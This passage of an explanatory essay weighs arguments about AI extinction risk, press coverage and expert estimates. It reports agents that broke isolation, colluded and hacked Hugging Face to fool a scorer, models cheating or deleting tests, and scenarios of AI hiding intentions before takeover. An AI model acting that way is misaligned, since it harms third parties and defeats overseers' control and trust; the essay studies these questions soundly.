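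But critics disagree about what the companies want. Kayser-Bril says the warnings helped them escape strict rules, while critics who allege regulatory capture say the warnings help bring strict rules about. Both could happen in different places, but evidence for one doesn't support the other.

Alexander answers with more of Amodei's history. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise on policy and ethics. To avoid an arms race, Hedley proposed that AI companies form a coalition that would eventually work with an international body. According to a New Yorker account that Alexander quotes, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win, so he evidently didn't see safety rules as a way to make a profit.

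That makes a secret plan less plausible, but the worry about capture remains, because critics fear a coalition of leading AI companies with a say in the rules even if its founders mean well. A law's exemptions, costs and enforcement are better evidence of whether it favours large companies than the sincerity of the people who asked for it.

### How reviewers received the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached the New York Times bestseller list within weeks, though the newspaper's reviewer, Stephen Marche, compared it to a Scientology manual. The Guardian made it a book of the day. Tom Whipple of The Times found its claims credible but hoped they were wrong, while New Scientist's Jacob Aron called the argument "fatally flawed" and recommended working on problems like climate change. In the Washington Post, Grace Byron complained of vague instructions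 and "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored", a line that Book Marks' *5 reviews you need to read this week* (2025) quoted.

Reviewers' opinions of the book did not reliably indicate how seriously they took the danger. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but called it "a chore to read". Collier, who worries about superintelligence herself, noticed that people who share that worry are tempted to praise anything that draws attention to it, and she resisted doing so. Mowshowitz collected the responses in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, where he judged the New York Times's separate profile of Yudkowsky fair and mostly accurate.

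Few reviewers accused Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to shut down much of the AI industry, of working for it. Adam Becker wrote in The Atlantic that they "are not grifters. They are just wrong", under a headline that called AI's doomsayers useful idiots. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, noted that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, but added that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

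### The coverage of September 2026

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September, and by the 25th his posts had 173 million views. On the 9th Hinton told Victoria Derbyshire, on the BBC's *Newsnight*, that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent was "not unreasonable". Ball reports that Derbyshire could only answer, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball was dismayed by how little anyone asked where such numbers came from. He thinks journalists assumed that the people who make the technology know best.

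Bender described the problem as "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". A researcher who trains models can say what the models do and what colleagues believe about them, but training models does not teach anyone how pandemics spread or how governments respond to attacks. An interviewer who treats all these as one kind of knowledge gives the guest too much authority. Marcus made much the same complaint about the coverage of Coxon. An earlier article by Ball, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), goes further, arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. That seems too strong, since outsiders would have known much less about private fears inside the companies if insiders had kept quiet.

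Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the press of falsely telling the public that software had reached human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. If reporters did say that, they misreported both the warnings and the science, because the argument that AI could cause human extinction doesn't depend on AI being aware.

The sceptics made mistakes too. *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) repeated a report that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most. Two days earlier, Marcus had warned that false accounts of Coxon's time there were circulating. Marcus also called it absurd to describe Coxon as entry-level, but in October Ball still called him "a junior researcher".

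Several journalists questioned the story, although some critics say the whole press fell for it. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) objected within two days that Coxon had not said what anyone should do. The next day, in Semafor, Albergotti (2026) argued in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that blind belief in the warnings would hide the risk of economic and social upheaval. The American left was divided. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) urged readers of The Nation to be afraid and regulate aggressively. Two days later, Jacobin dismissed the warnings as a sales pitch. Linehan (2026) argued in an Irish Times media column, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, that all this coverage left readers short of answers.

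These individual articles can't show what most people saw. A systematic count of headlines would be a better guide. Hoes and Gilardi cite one such study, of British news about AI, by Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins. It found that alarmist coverage often drew on existential themes, but it dates from the first wave of interest in ChatGPT.

### Who pays for the warnings and the backlash

Reporters and campaigners have examined the funding on both sides of the debate. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) points to $336 million that Coefficient Giving had directed to AI safety research. It argues that such funding helps make superintelligence look like humanity's most urgent question, ahead of democratic government, the environment and corporate accountability.

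Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, examined attacks on people who warn about AI. Within days of Coxon's resignation, many accounts on X were calling them a "doomer cult", agents of the left or a front for big technology companies. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from the period and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including attacks on METR. All nine had existed for a long time but rose sharply after the resignation.

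Many of the most active accounts had ties to the AI industry or the White House. They included the political groups Leading The Future and Innovation Council Action, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this political work. The White House reposted a message calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and around the same time President Trump called fears of an AI takeover "a HOAX".

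Johnston clearly sympathises with the safety groups, but he accepts that they too are well funded and that powerful interest groups deserve suspicion. He searched for posts that attacked safety advocates, so he can show which attackers posted most but not what share of the whole discussion they made up. People with shared interests can also write similar posts without coordinating. Some of the heaviest posters had no known connection to the industry, and a few were left-wing critics who think the safety movement is industry hype.

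The spending against regulation shows that not everyone in the industry benefits from frightening people, but it is still consistent with the capture charge. Venture capital firms make their money from young companies, so they would have good reason to fight rules that only the largest AI companies could afford to follow.

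## Whether AI systems acquire unintended goals, and whether there would be time to correct them

Pinker's confidence depends on engineers noticing when an AI system pursues something they never intended, and fixing it. Yudkowsky thinks training leaves AI systems with such goals, and that the first serious failure will leave no one alive to learn from it. By December 2026 there was evidence on both points. AI agents had broken rules without being asked to, and AI companies had published figures on how much of their research their own systems could do.

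### Telling a goal from a mistake

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests, and the agent deletes the tests. It may have deleted them by accident, or it may have learned to do this during training, where a missing test counted as a pass. It may be playing a role, if something in its instructions resembles the start of a story about a rogue computer. Or it may have a goal in the sense that Stockfish has the goal of winning at chess, in which case deleting the tests is only one of many ways it could pursue that goal.

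The result is the same in every case, so someone has to change the situation and see what the agent does next.

| Explanation | What to expect when the situation changes |
|---|---|
| Accident | The agent restores the file once someone points out the mistake |
| Learned shortcut | The trick recurs on similar tasks and stops when it no longer pays |
| Role-play | The behaviour disappears when the wording changes |
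| Persistent goal | The agent finds a new route when someone blocks the old one, does so in unfamiliar settings, and gives up other rewards for it |

These explanations overlap. Deleting tests is a narrow trick, but "get this task marked as a pass, whatever it takes" applies to any task and can require a lot of planning, so a general enough shortcut is hard to distinguish from a goal. An agent that is only role-playing a villain can still do real damage if it has access to a bank's computers.

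How long an agent's aim lasts matters most to the extinction argument. An agent that has the same aim in every task might have reason to behave well for months while it waits for an opportunity to pursue it, whereas an agent whose aim ends with its task has little reason to do so.

Investigators can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This is often revealing, but the written reasons may not be the ones that produced the action.

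### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use it to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI had relaxed its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

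Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The incident began with tasks the agents couldn't do. The test's makers think 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

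Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without doing it. But they had also read the paper describing the test, and they concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had got the answer. They looked for a way to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check their methods, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

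The known damage was small. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that the intruder accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker in July that the agent had not gone rogue but had just cheated: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." The detailed reports that appeared a month later partly support him. The agents' aim grew out of the task and doesn't seem to have involved hostility to people.

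OpenAI's explanation is also fairly mundane. An earlier training run had rewarded elaborate cheating. Training on teamwork had probably taught the models to cooperate, and they did so even where no one had allowed it. They rarely gave up, even on impossible tasks, and they took on goals that other agents suggested. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

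But it's a stretch to say that the agents did what OpenAI asked. Their instructions limited them to the specified flaw, and Wijk and colleagues found that they recognised the attack as out of scope. One agent called it "arguably unauthorized" in its chain of thought, then justified it and continued. In Stokel-Walker's article, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

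Others found the details much more alarming. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that LessWrong readers would have dismissed the same events as too neat if someone had posted them as fiction. The agents collected access, credentials and allies, which are useful for almost any purpose, much as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Some stopped working on their own tasks to look for things that might help the group. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the others, which is hard to explain as a shortcut to a better score.

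The agents clearly showed persistence within the test. When OpenAI rebuilt the system that earlier agents had used to communicate, new ones found another way to do so almost at once. There is less evidence of a goal that lasts from one setting to the next. The hundredfold drop suggests that the agents' surroundings mattered a great deal. Role-play may also have contributed, because agents that called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective" drew in nearly every newcomer at the height of the attack. A few refused, including one that described what it saw as "clearly unethical".

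A single model therefore produced both attackers and objectors, which looks more like Amodei's picture of a model with many possible characters than like a machine with one fixed aim. The result still supports two of MIRI's premises, that training can leave behaviour its makers didn't choose and that capable systems find ways round obstacles. It provides very little evidence about whether such systems would end up with goals incompatible with human survival. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and the extinction argument depends heavily on both.

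### How often models cheat

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden piece of text by a set route and under clear rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in the study took shortcuts or broke the rules, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1 per cent. The five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the behaviour is not limited to one company.

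Different training may reduce the habit. After July, OpenAI said it was expanding training that rewards agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

A model's cheating rate can't show whether it has a persistent goal, because the rate counts actions and not the reasons for them. A model that cheats in most of its runs may have learned a crude trick that works nearly everywhere and would do nothing dangerous outside a test. A model that rarely cheats may have learned to be honest, or it may have learned which situations look like tests.

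A low rate of cheating can also produce many cases. If a company ran 10,000 agents and each had a 1 per cent chance of cheating, about 100 would cheat. That might not matter if they worked separately, but in July agents passed their discoveries on to hundreds of others.

In February, before the incident, Bengio and more than a hundred other experts concluded in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, though they were improving at relevant ones, such as working without supervision. The July incident fits that assessment fairly well. The agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, but the company shut out the remaining ones two days later.

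### Why speed matters

The July incident gives a rough idea of how long it takes to learn from a failure. An agent first left a message for other agents during training on 12 May. An OpenAI team saw some of this activity later that month, but the people who handled a related fault in early July didn't understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, and the company published its explanation on 26 August, about fifteen weeks after the first message.

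A company can go through that process three times between generations of models if a new one arrives once a year. But if a new one arrives every five weeks, the company gets its explanation three generations late, for a system no one uses any more. This is the danger in recursive self-improvement, where better systems produce their successors sooner while people still need weeks to notice a fault, argue about it and test a repair. At some point the next system may be too capable to contain, and its makers will be relying on lessons from much weaker ones. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in September that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement.

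AI might also speed up the repairs, because it can make investigations much faster, but people may then have to trust the kind of system they are investigating. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis in six days, and say they could not have studied so many records in that time without it. But the AI made errors that they didn't catch for some time. They were also using GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

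Pausing training is another way to gain time. After the incident, OpenAI paused one stage of training on its latest models, and at the end of August its largest planned run was still on hold. This is how learning from failure should work, but the pause depended on the failure being obvious, limited and embarrassing. A company that sees no clear failure, or has a rival close behind, may not pause.

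### How much research AI can do

Yudkowsky and Christiano both think AI progress could become far too fast for this kind of learning. Thorstad doubts that AI improvements speed up further improvement so strongly, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles outside the laboratory to slow progress. By late 2026, the AI companies' own research was the best source of evidence.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates that when researchers gave the company's agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 per cent of them unaided in October, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that delivers models to users.

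Doubling the success rate on short tasks has a much larger effect on long ones. Imagine a project that needs five such tasks in a row, with no help from a person and the same independent chance of success at each:

March: 0.23 × 0.23 × 0.23 × 0.23 × 0.23 ≈ 0.0006

October: 0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 ≈ 0.02

The chance of finishing the project rose about 32-fold in seven months, but it would still fail 98% of the time. People can cite this result either to support concern about the speed of progress or to justify scepticism. The underlying rates also depend on which tasks researchers chose to give the agents. The improvement would look larger than it was if researchers had learned which tasks suited the agents, and smaller if they had started assigning more ambitious ones.

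A few days later OpenAI released another set of figures, on pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the later training that teaches it to carry out tasks:

loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the correct next word)

A lower pretraining loss is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, plotted the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training, would have suggested a slowdown.

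The bend in the line is striking, but it is not direct evidence that AI caused it. The steeper part covers less than a year, and OpenAI took the measurements on its own code, so the gains may be smaller on other subjects. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled for two years to make its pretraining runs larger, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, OpenAI was clearing a backlog and starting to use computing power that it previously couldn't. That can produce a very fast year, but the gains from clearing that backlog would not recur.

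Two general indexes of AI capability stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

Models can also become more capable with little change in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and noted that loss does not depend on this stage.

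People also disagree about whether the capability indexes show a self-reinforcing loop. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments on LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in late 2026 that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and that Anthropic's did in late 2025. AI agents that help with research, which many people credit for Anthropic's speedup, were too weak to explain OpenAI's, which was about the same size. Each company may instead have got one large boost from reinforcement learning, at different times. A self-reinforcing loop should have made each company speed up repeatedly.

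### Whether AI can invent what it needs

OpenAI's figures on research tasks leave out a harder part of the work. Its researchers had already decided what needed doing and passed on a piece of work lasting a few hours. To invent a better way of training AI, someone first has to decide what is worth trying. An organisation could automate nearly all of the first kind of work and still wait for people to do the second. If AI did its share instantly, the most it could speed up research would be

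speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the time that still needs people

If people still have to do half the work, AI can at most double the speed of research, and if they have to do a tenth, it can make research at most ten times as fast. The last few tasks that AI can't do, which may include choosing good ideas, therefore greatly limit how fast research can go.

Relying on that for long would be unwise. AI systems were producing new mathematics by the autumn of 2026, so they could plainly come up with some kinds of ideas, but a new training method, unlike a proof, needs expensive experiments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also found that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure. One generation of models failing a test may be weak evidence about what the next generation can do.

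These results make it likely that AI was already speeding up AI research, but they are weak evidence for a loop that could run without people. Even progress that isn't explosive could be too fast for people to correct problems, if it produces new systems before they understand the old ones. In 2026, OpenAI took fifteen weeks to explain one failure.

### What would move each side

Another case of a model cheating would change few minds, because both sides expect more such cases. Pinker's view would be much harder to defend if a model pursued the same unrequested goal across unrelated tasks, even when this didn't improve its score, and continued after its developers had trained it to stop. His view would be harder still to defend if the model gave up rewards to pursue that goal.

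Yudkowsky predicts that a system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour will. A natural test is to put successively more capable models in situations unlike their training and see whether they cheat less. If they did, his prediction would look less likely. He could still reply that a system too weak to overpower humans has good reason to behave well, so the most persuasive evidence would have to come from examining the models' internals to identify their goals and check that training had actually changed them.

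Researchers could test how quickly AI might improve by asking each new generation of models to find a better way to train AI, then comparing the results with methods that people invented after the models' training ended. If models began to match those methods, and companies adopted what they found, one of the best reasons to expect slow progress would no longer hold. OpenAI's loss figures for 2027 will also provide evidence about speed. A return to the old rate would suggest that the 2026 rate came from clearing a backlog, but another year at the new rate, without a matching rise in computing power, would be much harder to explain that way.

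## Whether a hostile AI could kill every human

Even if developers built an AI system that pursued goals they never intended and became too capable for them to correct, it would still have to kill more than eight billion people, across every inhabited continent, to cause extinction. Marcus has never seen a convincing account of how it would do this. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation prompted the alarm of September 2026, has struggled to provide one. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes him as saying that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

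In May 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, made a serious attempt to determine whether a hostile AI could kill every human in its report "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence". Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led the work, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

### Three routes to extinction

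Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

Of the three routes they examined, nuclear war was the least likely to kill everyone. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads between them. Even if an AI launched them all, the explosions could not reach everyone, the fallout could not contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. An enormous number of people would die, but Vermeer expects some would survive and might rebuild.

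RAND also considered how an AI might start such a war. A government could give it a role in launch decisions, or the AI could deceive officials with false warnings or break into the control systems. According to ABC News, RAND thought that existing safeguards prevented this "at present" but might not always do so. Safeguards can weaken, and an AI might learn to get around them, but greater intelligence would not make the existing warheads more powerful.

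RAND took engineered disease more seriously. Vermeer's team judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone infected, and that AI could help spread it around the world quickly. But some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and to kill everyone, the AI would have to reach them all. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that its researchers couldn't tell whether this was a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility".

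The third route, deliberate climate change, came closest to refuting their hypothesis. People could survive faster warming from carbon dioxide by moving towards the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit to live. RAND called this "a true extinction threat" but found it unclear what AI would contribute. An AI would have to run a chemical industry on that scale and hide it from international monitors.

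An attacker could also combine methods. A disease would not have to kill as many people if something else killed the survivors, and a small group of survivors might not live through the next natural disaster. The RAND team therefore concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible. This conclusion doesn't give a probability, and three people failing to find an easy method is only modest evidence that none exists.

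Vermeer doesn't think the remaining risk justifies shutting down AI development, because people want its benefits. He instead favors fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for new diseases. These measures would help whether the attacker was an AI or a person.

### Why some people would probably survive

A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave a large city's worth of people:

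8.3 billion × 0.0001 = 830,000 survivors

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually rebuild the human population. To reduce 830,000 plague survivors to 5,000, an attacker would have to kill more than 99 per cent of them.

Where those survivors are matters as much as how many there are. If they caught the disease and recovered, a town of 50,000 would have about five survivors, who might not be able to feed themselves. If the disease never reached them, they may be living in complete communities with their families, tools and skills. A submarine crew eventually has to return for food, but an island village with its own crops and fishing boats doesn't. The scholarly article *Extinction of the human species* explains that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children.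 People would also have to fail to understand the threat in time to respond.

### Machines need maintenance

RAND concluded that an AI would need four things, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that would do the killing
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

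The first condition is too strict as a general rule. Soares expects people to die as a side effect of an AI's other projects, without any intention to kill them. RAND's claim covers only the three routes it studied, each of which would take deliberate effort.

AI systems have recently improved at some of what the second condition requires. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into a well-defended simulated network without human help in every completed run. On the third condition, Axios reports that AI systems would have to get much better at hiding their actions and evading oversight, among other things, before they could take control.

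The fourth condition gives people the most protection for now. Power stations need fuel and repairs. Data centres need cooling and spare parts, and new chips come from factories that depend on suppliers in many countries. RAND's researchers expect that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI relies on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI would then stop working before it could kill the survivors on islands and in bunkers.

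Instrumental convergence therefore works partly in people's favour. An AI that aims to keep itself running has reason to keep the engineers alive as long as it needs them. An AI without that aim could attack anyway, but it would have trouble killing everyone.

This protection would end once robots could do the work, including mining, repairs and building more robots. RAND thought that generally capable robots would have to be common before an AI could carry out the disease scenario by itself. Critics reply that an AI could hire or trick people into doing the physical work. That might be enough to start an attack, but the AI would still need robots to keep the electricity on after those people died.

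### An AI that waits

An AI that understood all this would have good reason not to attack early. It could make itself useful, gain people's trust, acquire factories and robots, and attack only when it no longer needed anyone. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the forecast Pinker criticised as improbable, tells such a story in its "race" ending. The forecast drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, competes with a Chinese one called DeepCent.

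| Date in the story | What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Agent-4, which does OpenBrain's research, cares about succeeding at its tasks and treats the company's rules as a nuisance | Training leaves a lasting goal that nobody intended |
| October 2027 | A committee of officials and executives sees the warning signs but votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | Fear of a rival two months behind outweighs inconclusive evidence |
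| November 2027 | Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 | An AI can solve an alignment problem that people couldn't, and hide what it is doing |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the US government | It is extremely persuasive, and no one can prove that it is disloyal |
| 2028 | AIs run industrial zones in both countries and build a million robots a month by the end of the year | Robots can do most physical work, and their factories multiply quickly |
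| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs agree on a shared successor, Consensus-1 | Misaligned rivals prefer a deal with each other to a deal with people |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the rest | It has too little regard for people to spare them, and its machines can reach every refuge |

This order of events removes most of the obstacles RAND found. In December 2027 Agent-5 could attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it keeps helping people. By late 2029 everyone knows the machines would win a war, yet people trust them more with each peaceful week. When the attack comes, robots already run the economy, so the AI can keep running without human maintainers and has plenty of time to search for survivors.

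The story needs all seven assumptions, and some are much less certain than others. The committee could easily vote the other way, as it does in the second, more hopeful ending, where it votes 6–4 to slow down and the researchers find enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. But Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that a real company would never catch a system like Agent-4. They also give Agent-4 a large advantage when it designs its successor, with 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed against about ten human alignment researchers.

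The robots have to multiply very fast. *AI 2027* suggests that the zones would double in size about once a year by themselves, and faster while they could trade with the human economy. The 18 months from the end of 2028 to the attack give

monthly output = 1 million × 2^(18 ÷ months per doubling)

If output doubles every 12 months, the factories are making 2.8 million robots a month by mid-2030 and have built about 32 million since the end of 2028, or one for every 260 people. If it doubles every three months, they are making 64 million a month and have built about 270 million. In the story, the robot economy has filled the industrial zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030, which seems to need growth closer to the faster rate.

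Slower factories would delay the attack but might not prevent it, because the AI in the story prioritizes success over speed. The extra years would help people only if they could still regain control. In the story, they probably lose that chance at the end of 2027, before the robots arrive in large numbers.

The last assumption has the least evidence. Consensus-1 kills people because they get in the way of more factories and solar panels. But according to a note in the story, if the AI valued the Earth, it could preserve the planet and take raw materials from Mercury and the asteroids. A system with that much industry could therefore leave people alone while giving up very little.

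Kokotajlo and colleagues call their forecasting task "impossible" and think the step from matching OpenBrain's research engineers to surpassing all humans at everything could happen about five times faster or slower than in their story. In November 2025 they added a note that their median estimates for AI able to match people at almost any mental task had been somewhat later than 2027.

### The scenarios in the news

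When reporters asked in September 2026 how AI could kill everyone, most answers involved weapons. Stuart Russell told the news agency AFP, in an interview published by Geo News, that an AI might use robots to make and spread new diseases, or hack early-warning systems to convince people they were under nuclear attack. The Associated Press also described nuclear war and engineered disease, along with the paperclip factories.

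RAND's analysis suggests that these scenarios are not equally dangerous. Hacking an early-warning system could start a war that killed an enormous number of people, but probably not everyone. Russell's disease scenario includes robots, which an AI would need if it meant to outlive its victims. He also suggested that a future AI might remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. It contains roughly a million billion tonnes of oxygen, millions of times the weight of gas in RAND's climate scenario, so only a system that already controlled most of the world's industry could attempt this.

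Russell offered it as an example of something people might not think of. He pointed out that chimpanzees probably couldn't list all the ways humans might wipe them out. This is a fair criticism of any study that checks only three routes. But it can't show that an easier route exists, and a superintelligence would still need energy, materials and some way of reaching people.

Both agencies also quoted sceptics. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher at SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments were "sci-fi" and helped the companies recruit. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that the situation was "still controllable".

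Many people who worry about these weapons worry mainly about human attackers. Russell thought misuse was the greater risk over the next year or two. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that when its journalists privately ask AI leaders what worries them most, nearly all name a deadly pathogen, usually one made by a person with an AI's help. Axios judges this plausible but not likely. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked a request for help with research that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous.

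An AI may need much less capability to help a human attacker cause a terrible pandemic than to take over, because the attacker already has a motive and can do the physical work. But to cause extinction, the attacker would also have to reach isolated communities, probably while running out of supplies and helpers. Misuse therefore adds more to the risk of mass death than to the risk of extinction.

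### Taking control is easier than killing everyone

A month after RAND published its report, a campaign group replied with the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). The group argues that RAND tested the wrong thing, because those who seize power seldom do it by killing everybody. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. As a share of the population, that is

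1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013 per cent

The figure leaves out the soldiers and other civilians who died in the invasion, and the German army was already in the country. In addition, the Dutch surrendered because they expected most people to live. People who believed that an AI meant to kill them all would have no reason to surrender, so the AI would have to hide its intentions until it was firmly in control. Even so, the example supports the group's main point that frightening or deceiving a population is far easier than exterminating it.

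Disempowering humanity would avoid most of the obstacles RAND identified. An AI that ruled through people could keep its engineers at work instead of replacing them with robots. It could ignore remote islands, because a few free villages would not give humanity back control of its future. It wouldn't need to want anyone dead, and if it took control gradually, it wouldn't need to attack. But it would have to stay in control permanently. Germany lost control of the Netherlands after five years because outside armies defeated it, whereas a worldwide takeover would leave no outside army to intervene.

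The Observatory adds that once people had permanently lost control, the AI would not need to act quickly. It could spend decades or centuries building whatever it lacked, and then kill everyone or leave people alone. Islands and bunkers make it hard for a sudden attack to kill everyone, but they would offer little protection against an AI with that much time.

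## How much weight expert estimates deserve

No experiment can show whether people would survive a superintelligence, and RAND's study of the physical obstacles did not give a probability, so any estimate has to rely on somebody's judgement. Many well-informed people have offered theirs. Alexander quotes Hinton's 2023 estimate of "between 10% and 50%" for the chance that his invention would destroy humanity. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, whose new organisation received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, put the chance that "we all die" at about 50 per cent.

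| Person | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 99.5% | AI killing the journalist Kevin Roose |
| Kokotajlo | about 80% | AI killing everyone |
| Irving | about 50% | Everyone dying because of smarter-than-human AI |
| Alexander | 20–33% | AI causing human extinction |
| Hinton | 10–50% | AI destroying humanity |
| Hubinger | more than 10% | AI killing all humans within ten years |
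| Nanda | at least 10% | AI causing human extinction |

These figures are estimates of different risks. Roose could die in a disaster that many other people survived. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, while Pinker points out that Alexander has not given dates. A risk over all time is at least as large as the same risk over ten years, so Hubinger and Alexander may not disagree.

The seven people are not a fair sample either. Reporters look for striking numbers, so a researcher who puts the chance at one in a million seldom makes the news. Learning what AI researchers generally think requires surveying many of them.

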